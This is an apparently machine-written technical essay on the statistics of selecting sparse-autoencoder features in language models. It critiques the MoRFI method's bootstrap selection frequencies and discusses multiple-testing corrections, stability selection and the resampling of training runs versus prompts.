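Near-ties also occur within a trajectory. For example, a feature may rise until half the facts are unknown and then level off, leaving its last four values nearly tied. The trend tests allow at most three falling pairs, but nine of the 24 possible orders of four values have more. If the order on the plateau depends only on the questions, the feature will very probably fail in at least one replicate, even though it responds strongly to unknown facts. If chance differences between the training runs are larger, they determine the order, and the feature passes or fails consistently for reasons unrelated to the questions.

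Hall and Miller also caution against resampling thousands of genes together, which they call the "synchronous" bootstrap. Each resample uses the same people for every gene, so the genes' resamples are dependent even if the genes are independent. MoRFI resamples features in this way. This mainly affects estimates that condition on one gene's data, so it probably matters less for a plain selection frequency.

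Researchers comparing gene activity in healthy and diseased tissue had to choose K well before interpretability researchers did. In *Selecting Differentially Expressed Genes from Microarray Experiments*, Pepe, Longton and colleagues (2003) proposed a "selection probability function", which gives the probability distribution of each gene's rank, and therefore the chance that the gene makes the top 10, the top 100 or any other list. They estimated it with the bootstrap and applied it to 23 normal and 30 cancerous ovarian tissues.

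A similar curve for each SAE feature would show which selections depend on setting K to 1,000. With the same replicates, raising K can add features to MoRFI's final list but cannot remove any. If, in every replicate, fewer than 1,000 features pass the trend tests, setting K to 1,000 has no effect and the selection frequency depends only on those tests.

The two methods resample different units. One resamples tissues, each either normal or cancerous, so its bootstrap captures the natural variation within each condition. The MoRFI experiment resamples questions, but its conditions apply to the models, which the bootstrap never resamples.

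### Can stability selection supply an error rate?

There is a well-known method that turns selection frequencies into a bound on false positives. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a selection procedure on many random halves of a dataset, drawn without replacement, and keep the variables whose selection frequency reaches a threshold $\pi$ above one half. If $F$ is the number of variables and $q$ the average number selected per half, then under certain assumptions the expected number $V$ of false selections satisfies

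$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{F}.$$

If this formula applied to MoRFI, the bound for Llama, with $q = 1{,}000$, $F = 32{,}768$ and $\pi = 1$, would be about 31 false selections in each direction. MoRFI kept 160 rising features for Llama, so at least four-fifths of them would be genuine on average.

The proof shows why this doesn't follow. In Shah and Samworth's version, the halves come in pairs that share no observations. If a feature has probability $s$ of selection in one half, both halves of a pair select it with probability $s^2$. A feature can reach an overall frequency of $\pi$ only if both halves select it in at least a fraction $2\pi - 1$ of the pairs. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, the probability of this is at most $s^2/(2\pi-1)$. For a feature with a 3 per cent chance per half and a threshold of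 1, the bound is 0.09 per cent. The method's power comes from the squaring, which depends on the two halves being independent evidence.

Two halves of the question set are roughly independent as samples of questions, but the answers come from the same 42 models. A feature that rises by chance during training will rise in both halves. Its $s$ will be close to 1, so under the theorem it is one of the features that a good procedure should find. The bound can still limit false positives due to the choice of questions, but not those due to training.

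Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound also requires the selection of noise variables to be exchangeable, which implies that each is equally likely to make the list. SAE features violate this assumption because they differ greatly in how often and how strongly they fire, so some are far more likely than others to show a large change by chance. Shah and Samworth avoid the assumption by bounding the number of selected variables with a low selection probability, whether or not they are noise. In their example, where a procedure picks 50 of 1,000 variables, their method with a threshold of 0.6 keeps on average no more than a quarter of the picks whose selection probability is below average.

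The size of the resamples also matters. Two of MoRFI's full-size replicates usually share many questions. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, a paper on combining stability selection with boosting, stresses that the original proof requires half-size samples and that larger ones would need a different bound. Shah and Samworth found that bootstrap samples give very similar estimates of selection probabilities, though most of their theory does not cover such samples.

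*2D Stability Selection* (2026), an extension, also requires that the procedure applied to each half use only that half. MoRFI violates this condition slightly, because the team chose the early-stopping points by accuracy on the full set of development questions. The remaining assumption, that the procedure does no worse than random guessing, is probably harmless.

Stability selection can work well when the resampled observations contain the relevant noise. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested it on 115 samples of a bacterium, using measurements of the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate of vitamin B2 production in each sample. They left six genes unchanged and shuffled the values of the rest across the samples, so that any link between the shuffled genes and vitamin production was accidental. An ordinary Lasso, tuned by cross-validation, selected 14 shuffled genes. Stability selection chose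 four unshuffled genes before any shuffled ones, and a variant that also randomised the Lasso's penalties ranked all six unshuffled genes ahead of every shuffled gene.

Their practical advice differs from MoRFI's settings. They recommend thresholds between about 0.6 and 0.9, find that results vary little within that range, and consider 100 subsamples sufficient. With a threshold of 0.9, the outcome would also no longer depend on the number of replicates, since a feature with a 0.999 chance of being selected in each replicate would pass almost every time. To keep the expected number of false selections at or below one with that threshold, they suggest $q = \sqrt{0.8F}$, which gives a shortlist of 162 features for Llama's SAE instead of 1,000.

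### How unstable are interpretability results in practice?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) used the bootstrap to measure how unstable circuit discovery is. Circuit discovery looks for the small set of connections inside a model that produces a given behaviour. It scores each connection by how much the output changes when researchers alter the signal passing through it, averages the scores over a set of prompts, and keeps the most important connections. Like MoRFI, it makes yes-or-no selections from noisy averages.

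They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three simple tasks: naming the right person in a short story, making a verb agree with its noun, and completing a date range with a later year. For each model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets and repeated the whole discovery process on each. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Identical circuits score 1. The average score was about 0.56, which is what two circuits of 100 connections each would score if they had 72 in common.

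| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Circuits from freshly generated datasets were more alike than those from bootstrap replicates, with an average overlap of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual connections are to sampling noise. But the comparison is hard to interpret, because a bootstrap replicate is supposed to imitate a fresh sample, so bootstrap and fresh datasets of the same size and make-up should give similar overlaps. The circuits' error rates also differ greatly. For Llama 3.2 1B on the naming task, the circuits failed to reproduce the model's answer 66 per cent of the time under the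 bootstrap and 15 per cent with fresh datasets. Something besides resampling probably differed between the two experiments.

The choice of method mattered at least as much as the data. In one analysis, the team varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for GPT-2 small on the date task. Of 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 in at least 30 per cent of circuits and seven in more than 80 per cent. The most frequent connection appeared in 91.5 per cent, so a rule like MoRFI's would have kept none of them. A bootstrap over prompts with fixed settings would miss this variation, just as MoRFI's frequencies do not reflect how the list would change with a different K.

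Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and how much the circuits' error varies. They tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum overlap for a stable circuit, which only one of the eight combinations in the table reaches. They also want researchers to justify their settings, test how much the results depend on them, and vary the strength of the interventions. Their evidence comes from three simple tasks and one family of discovery methods, but any method that averages noisy scores and then applies a cut-off could have the same problem.

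It would be useful to add the overlap between shortlists to MoRFI's results, because the size of the final list is a poor guide to it. If all of Llama's rising shortlists were full, 160 features would appear on every one, and the other 840 places could change from replicate to replicate. The average overlap could be as low as about 0.1 if different features filled those places each time, or close to 1 if the same features filled them in nearly every replicate.

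## How many features would trend by chance, and how is that corrected?

A selection frequency doesn't show how long MoRFI's list would be if unknown facts affected no features. For the trend tests, we can work this out exactly if we ignore the noise from the choice of questions and assume that a feature's seven means differ only because of independent random effects of training. The means are then exchangeable, so all 5,040 orders are equally likely, and the chance of passing is the share of orders that pass.

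### Counting the orders that pass

A trajectory passes as rising if at most three of its 21 pairs fall. To count these orders, build each one by placing the values from smallest to largest. Each new value is larger than everything already in the row, so it creates no falling pairs at the end of the row, one if it goes one place earlier, and so on. The second value can create at most one falling pair and the seventh at most six. The number of orders with exactly $k$ falling pairs is therefore the coefficient of $x^k$ in

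$$(1+x)(1+x+x^2)\cdots(1+x+\cdots+x^6).$$

| Falling pairs | Orders | Running total | Share of 5,040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.14% |
| 2 | 20 | 27 | 0.54% |
| 3 | 49 | 76 | 1.51% |

An unaffected feature thus passes as rising about 1.5 per cent of the time, and as falling equally often. This risk is small for one feature, but an SAE has tens of thousands of them.

| Base model | Features in the SAE | Expected by chance, per direction | Kept as rising | Kept as falling |
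|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 494 | 160 | 261 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32,768 | 494 | 713 | 463 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 65,536 | 988 | 642 | 611 |

Five of the six lists are shorter than the number of features that would pass the trend tests by chance. The exception is Gemma's list of 713 rising features. Features that respond to similar text tend to move together, which makes the chance count vary more. If features were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of 22, and 713 would be far too many to attribute to chance. If they moved in groups of 100, the standard deviation would be about 220, and 713 would be only one standard deviation above average. The length of the lists alone is therefore not evidence that unknown facts affected any of the features.

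The chance count of 494 per direction is probably too high, so comparing the selected features with it doesn't show that they are false positives either. Features that never fire on the questions cannot pass, and if only 10,000 of Llama's features fire, the chance count falls to 151 per direction. Features that really respond to unknown facts cannot be false positives, so they lower the count further.

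Requiring a feature to be selected in every replicate also lowers the figure, but by how much is hard to estimate. A trajectory with three falling pairs fails if a fourth pair falls in any of the 1,000 replicates, while a perfectly ordered one fails only if four pairs fall in the same replicate. If only perfectly ordered trajectories passed, chance would leave six or seven features per direction. If random variation from training were much larger than the noise from the questions, nearly all 494 would pass.

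The number of features that pass the trend tests on the ordinary means, without resampling, would be more informative. Algorithm 3 already identifies these features to exclude them from the control group. If 5,000 of Llama's features passed the test for a rising trend, only about a tenth of them would be expected to pass by chance.

### The argument against correcting

Dimakopoulos and colleagues rely on their other requirements instead of a correction, but most of these do little against chance. Using two trend tests is no stricter than using Mann-Kendall alone. If about 494 features pass by chance in a replicate, the top-1,000 shortlist can hold all of them, and even Mistral's 988 would usually fit or nearly fit. Requiring a place in every replicate still keeps features whose order comes from accidents in the 42 models. That leaves steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's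 direction inside the model, as the main safeguard. Steering does add a filter, but it measures whether a feature can change the model's answers, which a feature with an accidental trend might also do.

### The smallest p-value that seven conditions allow

The oldest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and counts a feature as significant only if its p-value is below the result. This keeps the probability of even one false positive, known as the family-wise error rate, below 5 per cent. The method works however the features depend on one another, because the family-wise error rate can't exceed the sum of each test's probability of a false positive.

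For 32,768 features the threshold is 0.0000015. With seven conditions, no feature can meet it, because even a perfectly ordered trajectory, the strongest possible result, has an exact two-sided p-value of about 0.0004. This is $2/n!$, or 2 divided by the number of possible orders of the $n$ conditions.

| Conditions | Smallest two-sided p-value | Perfectly ordered by chance, out of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
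| 5 | 0.017 | 546 |
| 6 | 0.0028 | 91 |
| 7 | 0.00040 | 13 |
| 8 | 0.000050 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.0000055 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.00000055 | 0.02 |

Ten conditions are enough, including for Mistral's larger SAE, but only for trajectories in which every pair is in order. More questions would not help, because they would make the seven means more precise without increasing the number of means.

Spearman's approximate p-values can hide this limit because they are zero for perfectly ordered trajectories. A researcher who corrected these p-values would still report the 13 or so features that chance puts in perfect order as highly significant. A straight-line fit also avoids the limit, by assuming that the errors are normally distributed. To remain significant after correction, a trajectory would then need a correlation with the condition of about 0.996 or higher, and seven values are far too few to check whether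 the assumption holds that far into the tails.

### Accepting a share of false positives

A researcher who wants candidates for further experiments can usually tolerate a few false ones. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the features declared significant. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses the FDR to screen for patterns in automatic prompt edits and describes it as much less conservative than Bonferroni and common in exploratory work.

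The standard way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $i$-th smallest with $0.05 \times i/m$.
3. Find the largest $i$ for which the p-value is at or below this limit.
4. Declare that feature and every feature ranked before it significant.

If none of the $m$ features had a real trend, about $mt$ of them would still have a p-value of $t$ or less. If $N$ features have p-values that low, at most about $mt/N of them are false positives. Benjamini-Hochberg chooses the largest cut-off $t$ for which $mt/N$ is at most 5 per cent.

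The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, or if they have a certain kind of positive dependence, in which small p-values tend to occur together. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure uses the same steps but divides every limit by $1 + 1/2 + \cdots + 1/m$, so that the guarantee holds under any kind of dependence. Here are all three corrections for five invented p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
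|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.0131 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.0219 |

Bonferroni and Benjamini-Yekutieli select only the first feature. Benjamini-Hochberg selects the first three. The second feature's p-value is above its own limit, but the feature is still selected because the third-ranked feature meets its limit.

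With seven conditions, p-values can take only a few fixed values, so we can calculate how many features would need to reach each value to pass the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The counts below are for an SAE with 32,768 features and include both rising and falling trends. "Out of order" means falling in a rising trend or rising in a falling one.

| Pairs out of order | Two-sided p-value | Expected by chance | Needed for an FDR of 5% |
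|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 13 | 261 |
| at most 1 | 0.0028 | 91 | 1,821 |
| at most 2 | 0.011 | 351 | 7,022 |
| at most 3 | 0.030 | 988 | 19,765 |

Benjamini-Hochberg could not select any features at the first step unless at least 261 were perfectly ordered. It could accept every feature that passes MoRFI's trend tests only if 60 per cent of the SAE's features passed. Benjamini-Yekutieli raises the minimum number of perfectly ordered features from 261 to 2,855.

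MoRFI kept 421 Llama features in total. If all of them were perfectly ordered in the original data, they would pass Benjamini-Hochberg, with an estimated 3 per cent false. If most had two or three pairs out of order, thousands of other features would also have to trend for them to pass. The team could check which case holds using the activations it already has.

Removing inactive features first also helps. With 10,000 active features, 80 perfectly ordered ones would be enough. Filtering is legitimate as long as it is based only on a feature's overall activity across all the models, without the mixture labels, because it then cannot favour features that happen to trend.

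### Shuffling the labels for all features at once

Bonferroni and Benjamini-Yekutieli are strict partly because they ignore how the features actually depend on one another. Westfall and Young's max-statistic method learns this from the data:

1. Shuffle the mixture labels, using the same shuffle for every feature.
2. Compute the trend statistic for every feature and record only the largest.
3. Repeat for many shuffles, or for all 5,040.
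4. For each feature, find the share of shuffles in which the largest statistic was at least as large as the one the feature had under the true labels. This share is its adjusted p-value.

A feature with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 has a stronger trend than the strongest among all 32,768 features in more than 95% of shuffles, so the method controls the family-wise error rate. If many features are near-copies of one another, they reach high values in the same shuffles, which automatically makes the correction milder.

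Rank statistics are still a problem with only seven conditions. A shuffle produces a perfect trend whenever at least one feature has the matching order. Seven conditions have 2,520 possible orders, counting each order and its reverse as one. If the SAE's features show $D$ of these orders, a perfectly ordered feature has an adjusted p-value of $D/2{,}520$, which is 0.05 or lower only if $D$ is at most 126. With 32,768 independent features, practically all 2,520 orders would appear, so the adjusted p-value would be about 1.

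A statistic that uses the size of the change can do better, because exact ties are rare. One option is the slope of the feature's activation against the share of unknown facts. A feature whose slope is far above any slope from the shuffles could have an adjusted p-value as low as 0.0004. However, the most active features would set the threshold for all the others. Dividing each slope by the feature's scatter would make the comparison fairer, but with seven values some features will have tiny scatter by chance.

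### Calibrating the length of the list

The same shuffles can test a weaker claim, that MoRFI's list as a whole is longer than chance would produce. The test reruns the entire selection after each shuffle of the mixture labels, including the 1,000 replicates, the top-1,000 shortlists and the requirement of a perfect record. Each shuffle must give all six models trained on a mixture the same new label. The shuffled runs show how many features the pipeline keeps when the labels carry no information.

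The test needs no new training, and most of the computation happens only once. Shuffling reorders the seven means in each replicate without changing their values, so every shuffle uses the same table of about 229 million bootstrap means for Llama.

Correlation between features changes the spread of the counts much more than their average. As an extreme case, suppose all 32,768 features had exactly the same trajectory. The average number passing as rising would still be 494, but every feature would pass in 76 of the 5,040 orders and none would pass in the other 4,964. The shuffled counts would show this spread correctly, whereas a formula that assumed independence would give a badly wrong spread.

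If MoRFI kept 600 features under the true labels and an average of 150 under shuffled ones, about a quarter of the 600 could be due to chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which MoRFI keeps at least 600 features, counting the true labels as one of the shuffles.

This p-value could not fall much below 0.03 if the real signal consisted mostly of perfectly ordered trajectories. Swapping two neighbouring mixtures barely changes such a trajectory, so it still passes the trend tests in 152 of the 5,040 orders, counting both directions. The true labels would then be hard to distinguish from those 152 orders. Counting only perfectly ordered features would remove this problem.

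The shuffled counts may also overstate how many features would trend by chance. If unknown facts strongly affect a feature, its seven means are far apart, and shuffling doesn't remove those differences. Such a feature can keep a perfect record under some of the wrong labels, where an unaffected feature, with closer means, would not. This makes the test conservative, which is the safer way to err.

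Errors in the other direction can occur if the labels are not exchangeable. For instance, neighbouring mixtures might share many training examples, which would make them resemble each other even if whether the facts were known had no effect. Shuffling along the training-length axis is even riskier because the models there may be successive stages of one run.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check, which is to run the complete analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism in question. The standard choice is a network with random weights, but the paper also suggests re-initialising only some blocks or using partially trained checkpoints. A random network can show whether an SAE feature reflects anything the model learned, while shuffled labels can show whether the feature follows the training variable.

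### Tests that the feature count leaves out

MoRFI tests each feature more than once, because it looks for rising and falling trends along two axes. With six training lengths, 6 of the 720 possible orderings pass as rising, which adds 273 chance passes per direction in an SAE of this size. This brings the total for Llama to about 1,530.

Searching more layers would produce more chance passes. The team examined only the middle layer because earlier research had located factual associations there. A search through all 32 layers of Llama, with an SAE of the same size at each, would cover about a million features and produce nearly 16,000 chance passes per direction for the share of unknown facts alone. Even eleven conditions would be slightly too few to meet the Bonferroni threshold.

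Trying several values of settings such as $K$, the significance level or the number of replicates also adds tests, though less visibly. If a researcher does this and reports the most attractive list, correcting for the number of features in that list is not enough. Fixing the settings in advance avoids the problem. Otherwise, one remedy is to repeat the search, with the same layers and settings, on every set of shuffled labels and record the best result each time.

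Researchers can also commit to the choices publicly before the analysis. Carlson (2025) recommends this in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* for the choice of SAE and for any filtering of features. This is easy with published SAEs, because the full list of features is fixed and anyone can see which ones a researcher left out.

### Corrections proposed for SAE features

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in the field, lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as tools that statisticians could still develop for interpretability. A few researchers have already adapted existing methods to SAE features. None of these methods was designed for trends across checkpoints, but they show which parts of the problem a correction can solve.

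Carlson's own method relaxes the family-wise error rate by limiting the probability of $k$ or more false positives, rather than of even one. He applied it to an experiment in which 1,033 people explained in their own words why another participant had joined a campaign against defunding the police. The experimenters randomly varied whether a message from that participant indicated joining before or after reading an article on the subject. Carlson ran the answers through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which SAE features fired at least once on each answer. Removing features that never fired left 12,005.

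To find the significance threshold, he used a form of the bootstrap. He first subtracted each feature's average from every respondent's value, which removes any real effect so that the bootstrap reflects the null hypothesis, as Hall and Wilson require. He then multiplied all of a respondent's results by the same random number, drawn from a normal distribution, which preserves the correlations between features. He recomputed the test statistics, kept the $k$-th largest, and repeated this 10,000 times with new random numbers.

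With $k = 1$, the ordinary family-wise error rate, he found two features, both related to mentions of articles. With $k = 5$ he found 11, including one for prestigious authors or institutions and one for words expressing uncertainty. The probability that five or more of the 11 are false is below 5 per cent, at least in large samples. Several of the 11 overlap in meaning, so there are fewer than 11 separate findings. The theory requires $k$ to stay very small, so the method can't be used to control the share of false positives in a list of hundreds.

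The same relaxation could be useful for trends. If features were independent, 20 or more of 32,768 unaffected features would be perfectly ordered less than 5 per cent of the time. A researcher who found 200 perfectly ordered features could then be fairly confident that more than 180 were real. Dependence between features would weaken that confidence considerably.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to test which features of a small model, Pythia-70M, carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. For each feature, he generated a knockoff, a synthetic copy designed to have the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the review's label. He fitted one regression to the originals and knockoffs together and measured how much larger each original's coefficient was than its knockoff's.

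An irrelevant feature should lose to its copy as often as it wins, so the number of features that lose by at least a given margin estimates how many irrelevant ones win by at least that margin. Enkhbayar chose the smallest margin at which one plus the number of losers was at most 10 per cent of the number of winners. Of 512 features, 129 won by at least this margin, so at most 11 lost by it.

The guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the originals. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which is a questionable model for features that are zero on much of the text. He also tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, because the method needs more observations than features and he had 4,096 sentences. He concludes that about three-quarters of the 512 carry no relevant information, but a relevant feature could easily miss the threshold if the sample is too small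 or another feature carries the same information.

Khera uses e-values in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so it exceeds 20 by chance at most one time in 20. Khera builds one for each feature from pairs of runs with and without the feature, and can stop collecting data at any point without inflating the error rate. To control the FDR at 5 per cent among $m$ features, the method finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$ largest e-values are all at least $m/(0.05k)$, and selects those $k$ features. This controls the FDR however the e-values depend on each other.

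The method selected six of 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the right person in a short story. Each of the six must have had an e-value of at least 297, and five had published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs selected none on the same data, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Because they add one to the number of losers, knockoffs select either no features or at least 20 at an FDR of 5 per cent. If Khera used that level for both methods, knockoffs could not have selected only six.

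E-values fit ordered conditions well. A feature gets an e-value of 2,520 if it is perfectly ordered in either direction and zero otherwise, so the average under exchangeability is exactly 1. With 32,768 features, Khera's rule selects the perfectly ordered ones if there are at least 261. Benjamini-Hochberg needs the same number, but Khera's rule holds under any dependence between features. Benjamini-Yekutieli would need 2,855 for the same guarantee. The researcher has to decide in advance to count only perfectly ordered trajectories.

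### When every feature is significant

With a large enough sample, too many features pass a Bonferroni correction. In *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025) used SAE features to search for unknown effects of a treatment in randomised trials, for example in videos of ants. They prove that if each feature is tested with a Bonferroni-corrected t-test, every feature with any trace of the effect eventually becomes significant as the trial grows. This happens because a feature that mainly represents one thing often responds slightly to another. The test statistic for such a weak response grows with the square root of the sample size, while the Bonferroni threshold stays fixed.

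Neural Effect Search selects only the significant feature with the largest effect, then tests the remaining features again while holding the selected one constant. It repeats this, with a Bonferroni correction each time, until no remaining feature is significant. A feature that was significant only because it correlates with a selected one should lose its significance in these later tests.

Checkpoint studies can easily have enough observations for small differences to pass a strict correction. If two models were each tested on 10,461 separate questions, a difference of only about 0.07 standard deviations would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 features. Two models trained on the same mixture with different random seeds might well differ by that much on thousands of features. So no feature passes a strict correction if the observations are seven mixtures, but almost all may pass if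 the observations are thousands of questions.

Correcting for multiple tests also does not show whether a feature affects the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features with a statistical importance test and a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey, and 39 features for this type of question passed the correction. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after the main analysis as an illustration. Their general argument is that data on which features accompany a behaviour do not determine the effect of intervening on those features.

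### What gene researchers did with short time series

Biologists faced nearly the same problem two decades ago, when they measured thousands of genes at a few time points. Two of their methods use the bootstrap but remove the trend before resampling.

In 2005, Storey and colleagues proposed fitting each gene's activity over time twice, once with a smooth curve and once with a flat line. Their statistic measures how much better the curve fits. To find out how large it gets by chance, they resample the deviations from the curve, add them to the flat line and fit both models again. The resampled genes have realistic noise but no trend. They compare the real statistics with the resampled ones to get p-values, then use those to estimate the FDR.

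Peddada and colleagues published a method in 2003 that is closer to MoRFI. A researcher lists the shapes of interest in advance, such as a steady rise or a rise followed by a fall, and the method finds the one that best fits each gene. To build the null distribution, it pools the samples from all time points and draws new groups from the pool, which breaks any link between gene activity and time. A gene that rises and then levels off still counts as never falling, so this method would be more likely than MoRFI's trend tests to detect features that reach a plateau.

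Peddada and colleagues' method needs several samples at each time point. For checkpoints, that would mean training several independent models per mixture, and two would be enough. With seven mixtures, there are about 681 million ways to assign the mixture labels to the 14 models. If a feature's activation rose from every mixture to the next, with no overlap between runs of different mixtures, its two-sided p-value would be about 0.000000003, far below the Bonferroni threshold.

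MoRFI's 42 models might already provide this kind of replication, since there are six for each mixture. If each model had its own random seed, a researcher could shuffle the mixture labels separately within each training length and add up the Mann-Kendall statistics instead of averaging the activations. Two training lengths would then give 25 million combinations of orders, enough for a perfectly consistent feature to meet the Bonferroni threshold for Llama. But if the training lengths are stages of a single run, they share most of their random variation, and the seven mixtures provide little more than seven observations.

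## Should prompts, features or training runs be resampled?

A bootstrap measures only the variation among the units it resamples. MoRFI resamples questions, so its selection frequencies reflect chance variation in which questions the team asked. Resampling features or training runs instead would support different claims.

### Run effects and prompt noise

The measured mean activation of feature $i$ at mixture $p$ has three parts:

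$$x_i(p) = \mu_i(p) + r_i(p) + \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{N}}\,\varepsilon_i(p).$$

The true level $\mu_i(p)$ is the average over all the models this training procedure could have produced. The run effect $r_i(p)$ is how far this model differs from that average, for example because of its random seed. The last term is prompt noise, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the feature's activation between prompts, $N$ is the number of prompts and $\varepsilon_i(p)$ is a random number with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,461 prompts, the prompt noise is about 1 per cent of $\sigma_i$.

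Suppose unknown facts have no effect on a feature, so its true level is 0.30 at every mixture. Its activation varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes the prompt noise 0.005. If run effects are typically 5 per cent of that standard deviation, or 0.025, the seven means might by accident be these:

| Mixture | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
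| Mean activation | 0.265 | 0.280 | 0.290 | 0.300 | 0.310 | 0.325 | 0.340 |

The closest neighbouring models have means 0.010 apart. If their activations on the same questions have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their means has a standard error of only 0.0022. A bootstrap replicate would then reverse the order of such a pair about twice in a million draws, so all 1,000 replicates would almost certainly show the same perfect rise. Giving every model the same draw of questions removes noise from real trends, but it also makes accidental trends more likely to persist across replicates, as does asking more questions.

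More questions also reduce the total error only slightly. With one run per mixture, the run effect and the prompt noise together come to 5.1 per cent of $\sigma_i$. Ten times as many questions would reduce this to 5.0 per cent, while a second independent run would reduce it to about 3.6 per cent.

*Memory or a Clock?*, a study of game-playing agents, uses a more detailed formula for experiments in which every run faces every test item. Applied to features, the formula in *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) gives the variance of a mean over $n_r$ runs and $N$ prompts as

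$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}\times\text{prompt}}^2}{n_r N}.$$

The second term reflects prompt differences that all models share, and it cancels out when researchers compare models on the same prompts. The third arises because some runs respond more strongly to particular prompts than other runs do. The original formula also has a term for the agents' random actions, which is unnecessary for an SAE because its activations on a fixed text are always the same. Only the first term doesn't change with the number of prompts.

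Dimakopoulos and colleagues report no repeated runs, so their results don't show how large run effects are for MoRFI, and the 5 per cent above is an invented figure. Measurements of accuracy elsewhere suggest that run effects often dominate, though by very different margins. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three training runs that differed only in their seed scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a mathematics test, while sampling new answers from one fixed model typically moved its scores by only about 0.006 on the larger tests. The gap was much smaller in a fine-tuning experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), where the variance between training seeds was roughly twice the variance from the choice of test questions. Features may behave differently from accuracy, so measuring run effects on them requires repeating some runs and comparing their mean activations.

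### Which claim does each scheme support?

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) separates claims about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. It introduced a bootstrap for claims about the procedure. The same distinction applies to trends in features.

| Resampled | Held fixed | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Models and features | These checkpoints would show the trend on other prompts of the same kind |
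| Features | Models and prompts | Other features of the same kind would, as a group, behave similarly in these checkpoints |
| Training runs | Prompts and features | This training procedure tends to produce the trend on these prompts |
| Training runs and prompts | Features | This training procedure tends to produce the trend on prompts of this kind |

Someone who wants to monitor or repair one model may need only the first claim. A change in one of that model's features is real even if it came from an accident of training. But the claim that unknown facts make a feature rise is about the training procedure, so supporting it requires more than one run.

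### The Multi-Bootstrap

The MultiBERTs are 25 versions of BERT, a language model from Google, trained on the same text with different initial weights and a different order of examples. To analyse them, Sellam and colleagues proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, which redraws runs and test examples at the same time:

1. From the $n_s$ training runs, draw $n_s$ with replacement.
2. From the $n_x$ test examples, draw $n_x$ with replacement.
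3. Compute the metric for every drawn run on the drawn examples, and average over the runs.
4. Repeat many times, and use the spread of the averages to estimate the error of the original one.

Here is an invented example with one feature's activations in three runs on four prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Run B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
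| Run C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The overall mean is 3.33. Suppose a replicate draws runs C, A and C, and prompts 3, 3, 1 and 2. Run C then has a mean of 5.5 and run A a mean of 2.5, so the replicate's value is (5.5 + 2.5 + 5.5)/3 = 4.5. Every run in the replicate gets the same prompts, as in MoRFI.

A comparison of two training procedures can be paired or unpaired. In a paired design, each run of one procedure has a partner in the other, as when a researcher takes 25 pretrained models and trains each one further. The bootstrap then uses the same draws of runs and examples for both sides, so anything a model shares with its partner largely cancels out. In an unpaired design, the two sets of models are unrelated, so the bootstrap draws runs separately for each side but uses the same examples for both. This treats the run errors on the two sides as uncorrelated, which overstates the uncertainty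 if they are positively correlated. If one side is a single published model, Sellam and colleagues recommend computing a confidence interval for the side with many runs and reporting where the single model falls relative to it.

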